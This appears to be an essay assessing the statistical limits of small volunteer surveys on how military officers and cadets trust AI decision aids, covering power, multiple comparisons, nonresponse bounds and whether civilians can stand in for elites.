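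Mistakes may also be harder to find. Kahn and colleagues note that AI now often errs by producing plausible but false output instead of failing obviously. An officer might need as long to check a fluent plan as to write one. More errors might therefore go uncorrected than in the aircraft task, although officers who have seen chatbots invent facts may be warier than the respondents of 2022. The cadets' sensitivity to a testing record could plausibly carry over to language models, but their 8% rate of following wrong advice almost certainly does not, because it depends on how easily they could check the picture.

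None of the experiments described here measured how officers use a plan that a language model has drafted. Lushenko's war-college planning exercise came closest, but he reported no measurements from it.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether survey answers predict reliance. Researchers could give staff officers an AI-drafted plan containing ten deliberate errors, tell a random half that the model had passed extensive testing, and count the errors left in each officer's final version. They could also leave out something essential, such as a casualty evacuation route, to see whether officers notice the omission. Before the officers started, the researchers would ask them how many errors they expected to find. If those who expected few errors also left the most in place, their answers would help predict reliance. If the answers were unrelated to the number of errors left, an armed force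 would learn more by watching its officers work than by asking whether they trust the software.

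## What small samples of volunteers can and cannot show

Even if officers act as their survey answers suggest, those answers come from a few people who chose to take part. Nearly 100 senior officers gave usable answers in Lushenko's war-college survey, and 236 cadets completed the aircraft task at West Point. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the officer corps from such numbers has to ask three separate questions:

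- Did the feature that the researcher varied really change the answers of the people who took part?
- How far from the true value could chance have pushed the estimate?
- Would the officers who did not take part have answered in the same way?

Lushenko's software chose at random which descriptions included full autonomy, so the lower ratings for those descriptions must come from the autonomy or from chance. The fewer the officers and ratings, the more chance could contribute. Random assignment can help identify what caused the lower ratings, but it can't show how the officers who ignored the invitation would have responded.

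### Why 800 ratings are not 800 officers

Lushenko wrote in his 2024 account that more than 800 ratings gave his survey strong statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. He is right about the nine features that the software varied. Each officer rated nine descriptions, so differences between generous and strict raters have little effect on the comparison.

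A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error at the 5% significance level. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed for 80% power. The precision effect has a standard error of about 0.023, so the survey could reliably detect effects of about 0.06. The effects of precision (0.11), full autonomy (−0.09) and international regulation (0.09) are all larger than that in magnitude.

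Rank and political views are different, because an officer has one rank however many descriptions she rates. Suppose that 100 officers divide into two groups of 50, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly what the published intervals imply. With one rating from each officer:

standard error = 0.25 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.05

smallest reliably detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

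The smallest gap between the groups that the survey could reliably detect is more than half a point on the original five-point scale, which is larger than the effect of maximum precision. The survey would miss a real gap of 0.07 about 70% of the time. Officers are also unlikely to divide evenly between the groups, which makes a real gap even harder to detect.

| Officers in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
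|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.14 |
| 25 and 75 | 0.16 |
| 10 and 90 | 0.23 |
| 5 and 95 | 0.32 |

Nine ratings per officer improve these figures, because an officer's average varies less than a single answer, but the gain is limited. If lasting differences between officers account for 30% of the variance in ratings, nine ratings each would reduce the 0.14 to about 0.09. A hundred ratings each would reduce it only to 0.08, because the researcher would know each officer's average precisely but would still have only 100 officers to compare.

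Lushenko's finding that trust varied little with rank is hard to interpret because a survey of this size would often miss a gap of 0.05 between ranks, which is as large as the effect of a high contribution to the mission.

### The congressional approval result

Lushenko's finding that officers who favoured congressional approval gave ratings 0.14 higher comes from comparing different people. Its *p*-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, so 0.14 is between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the standard error is about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.01 to 0.29. The true gap could be zero or more than a full point on the five-point scale.

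A standard error of 0.08 is well above the 0.05 for the even split in the example. If the officers answered yes or no and their ratings had a spread of 0.25, only about a dozen of them would be on one side. Other explanations are possible, such as a graded answer scale, but the result may depend on very few people's opinions.

The number of comparisons is a further reason for doubt. Lushenko treats 10% as his standard threshold for significance, so a comparison with no real effect still has a one in ten chance of appearing significant. His nine features produce at least 22 comparisons with a baseline level. If none of the features mattered, about two comparisons would still be significant, and the chance of at least one false positive would be about 90% if the tests were independent (1 − 0.9²²). A 5% threshold would cut the expected number to about one and the chance to about 68%. Lushenko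 also tested interactions between features and the influence of officers' own characteristics, which adds to the number of comparisons.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 22 tests at the 5% level, an effect needs a *p*-value below 0.0023. The effects of civilian casualties, maximum precision and full autonomy pass, with *p*-values below 0.001. International regulation passes in the model with control variables. The effects of an intelligence role, a protective role, a high contribution to the mission and congressional approval do not pass. Readers can rely on the results that pass, but the correction is strict and will reject some real effects, so the others need another study.

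### Why significant results from small samples are often too large

Suppose officers who favour congressional approval do rate the systems higher, but only by 0.05. With a standard error of 0.08, an estimate has to exceed about 0.13 to be significant at the 10% level. That would happen about one time in six, and those estimates would average about 0.17, with each more than two and a half times the true gap. Lushenko's 0.14 is therefore about what we would expect from a study of this size if the true gap were small and the estimate happened to reach significance.

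The estimate for precision has much less of this problem because it is almost five standard errors from zero. Nearly every repetition of the survey would find a significant effect, not only the repetitions that overestimated it.

In the model by Kahn and colleagues, a West Point cadet's odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times a civilian's. Given the model's standard error, the ratio had to be below about 0.48 for cadets' odds to be significantly lower at the 5% level. If the true ratio were 0.6, the study would have found a significant gap only about 28% of the time, and would have overstated the gap whenever it did.

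Political science studies have an average statistical power of just 11%, compared with 18% in economics, according to an estimate cited in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). At 11% power, a study's estimate must be about 2.7 times the true effect to be significant at the 5% level.

### The cadets who did not answer

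The respondents chose to take part, but all these calculations treat them as a random sample from some larger group. The confidence intervals therefore don't account for any differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

At West Point, 293 of the 529 invited cadets did not complete the survey, and nobody knows how they would have handled wrong advice. The model's rate of following it was 8.3% among respondents, who were 44.6% of those invited. If none of the other cadets would ever have followed wrong advice, the rate among all 529 would be 0.446 × 8.3%, or about 4%. If all of them always would have, the rate would be about 59%, because nonrespondents would add another 55 percentage points. The economist Charles Manski developed this method, which assumes nothing about the missing people. Accounting for sampling error, using the 95% confidence interval around the 8.3% (4.4%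 to 12.1%), widens the range only slightly, to between 2% and 61%.

Nobody believes the extremes, and milder assumptions narrow the range a great deal.

| If the 293 other cadets had followed wrong advice | Rate among all 529 |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Half as often as respondents | 6% |
| As often as respondents | 8% |
| Twice as often as respondents | 13% |
| As often as the civilians (18.2%) | 14% |
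| Always | 59% |

The respondents may well have been more careful than their classmates. The tiny course bonus probably appealed most to cadets who want every mark they can get, and such cadets may also examine a wing tip more closely. But to bring the whole group up to the civilians' rate, the missing cadets would have had to follow wrong advice 26% of the time, which is about three times the respondents' rate and well above the civilians' own. That is hard to believe of students at the same academy on the same course, so the gap with civilians would probably remain if every cadet had answered. The 8.3% figure is less certain, and 6% to 14% is a fairer range for the course as a whole.

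Kahn and colleagues describe their sample as a representative cross-section of West Point cadets because the course is compulsory. The compulsory course supports that claim for the 529 cadets who received the email, but not for the 236 who answered it.

The course director could compare the cadets who answered with those who did not, using the grades, majors and other records the academy holds for all 529. Better still, researchers could pick 50 of the cadets who did not answer at random and persuade every one of them to take the survey, perhaps in class time. If those 50 made mistakes at the same rate as the original respondents, the estimate for all 529 would have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points either side. Those 50 randomly chosen cadets would improve the estimate more than several hundred extra volunteers would.

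### The war colleges' missing officers

The same calculation for the war colleges requires knowing how many officers Lushenko invited, but neither the main text of his article nor his 2024 account gives a response rate. If he had invited 400 officers and 100 had answered, the average trust score of 0.64 among respondents would be compatible with an average anywhere from 0.16 to 0.91 among all 400. If he had invited 200, the range would be 0.32 to 0.82.

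The estimated effects of individual features are less vulnerable to missing responses than the average score is, but some are more vulnerable than others. If 300 of 400 invited officers again did not respond, maximum precision would make no difference overall only if those 300 trusted a system slightly less when it was more precise, which makes little sense. But the effect of full autonomy (−0.09) would disappear if the missing officers preferred it by just 0.03. Some officers might well have that preference, and those already comfortable with autonomous systems might see no reason to fill in a survey about trusting them.

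Who declines to take part matters as much as how many decline. *Elite Experiments* (Duck of Minerva, 2021), a guide by political scientists who have run such studies, reports that elites took part more readily when they understood what they would gain and when promises of anonymity and approval by an ethics board made them feel safe. Lushenko had ethics approval and removed identifying details from the data. Even so, an officer who works on a classified AI programme, or who thinks her service's plans for AI are foolish, has more reason than most to decline.

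Once readers know a survey's response rate, benchmarks would help them judge it. Vis and Stolwijk set out to provide benchmarks for surveys of political elites, by country, survey method and type of elite. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have unusual respondents if the same sort of person declines every time.

### Two descriptions of one sample

In 2024, Lushenko wrote that his sample was "not representative of the U.S. military, nor the U.S. Army and Navy" and called it a convenience sample. In the 2026 article, he described it as "representative of senior military officers attending these premier institutions".

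Both statements could be true, because they concern different populations. The students at two war colleges are a selected group, so even a perfect sample of them would be a poor guide to the army's captains. The later claim is narrower than it sounds, but it still needs evidence. Lushenko could provide it by reporting the response rate and comparing the respondents' ranks, services and ages with the colleges' class lists. The fact that most respondents were between 36 and 55 is weak evidence, because the same would be true of almost any group of war-college students.

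He also argues that these officers are a hard test of his expectations, because their age and the military's caution about new technology may prime them to distrust AI. An effect found among the least receptive people should be easier to find among others. This argument works only if the respondents are unreceptive. Officers who volunteer for a survey about AI may be more interested in it than their classmates, and the average rating, about halfway between neutral and trust, does not suggest that they were unreceptive.

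### Whether civilians can stand in for officers

Officers are so hard to recruit that researchers often ask whether members of the public can stand in for them. In the best-known study of this question, published in 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 treatment effects from 26 studies that had run the same experiment on an elite sample and on ordinary people. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in 39 cases, and in only 19 after he corrected for the number of tests. In a separate analysis of surveys from 1975 to 2018, he compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 leaders with those of 20,479 members of the public. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year.

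If that is right, most gaps between elites and the public come from ordinary differences such as age and education, and a researcher can remove them by choosing civilians who resemble officers. Other work supports this. Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

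Guntermann and Lenz reran Kertzer's analysis of the experiments and found that it held up in most of their checks, but they doubted how much it could show. Few of the treatments had a significant effect, only 28 on the public and 30 on the elites. If a treatment changes nobody's answers, the two groups will appear to react alike whatever the real differences between them. Elites and the public differed in 12 of the 28 cases (43%) where the treatment affected the public, and in 19 of the 30 (63%) where it affected the elites.

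The 63% is probably too high. The elite samples were small, so the effects that reached significance tend to be overestimates, which makes the gap with the public look wider than it is. Guntermann and Lenz warn that they have too few cases for strong conclusions. Kertzer's low count of differences is not strong evidence of similarity, because a test with little power usually finds no difference even when there is one. With 11% power, researchers would detect only about 18 differences in 162 comparisons even if every pair of groups truly differed.

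The experiments on military AI are among the cases where the treatment worked, at least for the officers and cadets. In the West Point study, describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the cadets' switching rate by 3.9 percentage points and the young civilians' by only 0.3. The difference between those effects has a standard error of about 1.4 points (*z* of about 2.7), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anyone who had studied only the young civilians would have concluded that a testing record hardly matters. The three-year gap between the surveys and the civilians' near-chance practice scores may explain some of the difference, but an armed force relying on the civilian results would still have been wrong about its cadets.

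Kahn and colleagues say that whether the public is a good proxy for elites matters less in their study, because they compare the two groups instead of substituting one for the other. The question still matters for the nine-country survey that supplied their civilian respondents, because Horowitz and Kahn hoped to learn something about elites from it.

Civilians seem most likely to be good stand-ins for officers on questions that depend on a motive most people share, such as wanting their own side to win. They are less likely to be good stand-ins on questions that depend on training or on responsibility for the result, which include most of what an armed force wants to know about AI decision aids.

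### When a large civilian sample is the better choice

A small survey of officers can mislead by chance, and a survey of civilians can mislead because civilians may react differently from officers, so the choice between them depends on which error is larger. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, a researcher who splits 9,000 civilians into two halves can detect a difference of about 0.015 between them. With two groups of 50 officers, the smallest detectable difference is 0.14. Lushenko's estimate of how officers react to precision has a standard error of about 0.02. If civilians' reactions differed from officers' by less than that, the civilian survey would on average come closer to the truth about officers than Lushenko's survey did.

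Nobody can know how far civilians' and officers' answers differ without asking some officers, and Guntermann and Lenz's results suggest that researchers should not assume the gap is small. A sensible plan would be to give the same conjoint survey to several thousand civilians and as many officers as possible, and to use the officers' answers mainly to check which of the civilian results hold. Researchers could also use the large civilian sample to estimate how features interact, for instance whether people accept civilian deaths in return for soldiers saved, which is hard to do with 100 officers.

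Elite samples can be larger than Lushenko's. Peez recruited 253 US executive staffers for a paired experiment with the public on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Splitting a sample of that size in half could detect a difference of about 0.09 between the halves, assuming one rating per person and the same spread.

Officers can also tell researchers things that civilians cannot. Comments like the war-college officer's about Chinese countermeasures can suggest features to include in the next survey, even when too few people make them for a statistical test.

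### Preregistration, pooling and replication

Lushenko preregistered his study, and his article lists nine expectations. Congressional approval is not among them, and he presents it as an additional finding, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for a later study. Guntermann and Lenz make the difference between planned and unplanned findings clear by marking the few parts of their analysis that they had not planned in advance. Preregistration helps reduce false positives, but it does not enlarge the sample or make up for the officers who declined to take part.

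Pooling data from several colleges adds respondents. The usual method weights each college's estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise estimates count for more. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.15 at one college (standard error 0.06) and 0.05 at another (standard error 0.03). The weights are about 278 and 1,111, and the pooled effect is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.027, lower than either college's. In their replication, Guntermann and Lenz found that a few very precise studies dominated such an average, so they also reported an unweighted one.

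They also found that combining similar treatments within the same study reduced the number of comparisons from 139 to 90 and raised the share with a significant difference between elites and the public from 12% to 23% after correction.

Lushenko has already combined two colleges, and because war-college classes change every year, he could repeat the survey with each new one. Five years at the same rate would give about 500 officers, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 between two equal groups, or a smaller difference if each officer gave nine ratings. Events during those years might change officers' views, but he could estimate the change by comparing classes. Pooling the classes would not correct for non-response. If the same kind of officer declined every year, the confidence interval would narrow around the same biased figure.

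A replication would have to be much larger than the original study to settle the question of congressional approval. If the true gap is 0.14, a study of the same size would reach the 10% significance threshold only about 56% of the time. Roughly 230 officers would be needed for an 80% chance of reaching the 5% threshold. If the true gap is half as large, which is quite possible because small studies often exaggerate effects, more than 900 would be needed.

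Lushenko could change the design instead of recruiting more officers. He could make congressional approval a tenth feature, with half of the descriptions saying that Congress has approved the system and half saying that it has not. Each officer would then rate both kinds, and he could detect an effect of about 0.06 with the 100 or so officers he already knows how to recruit. Random assignment would also let him conclude that approval caused the higher ratings, which he cannot do now.
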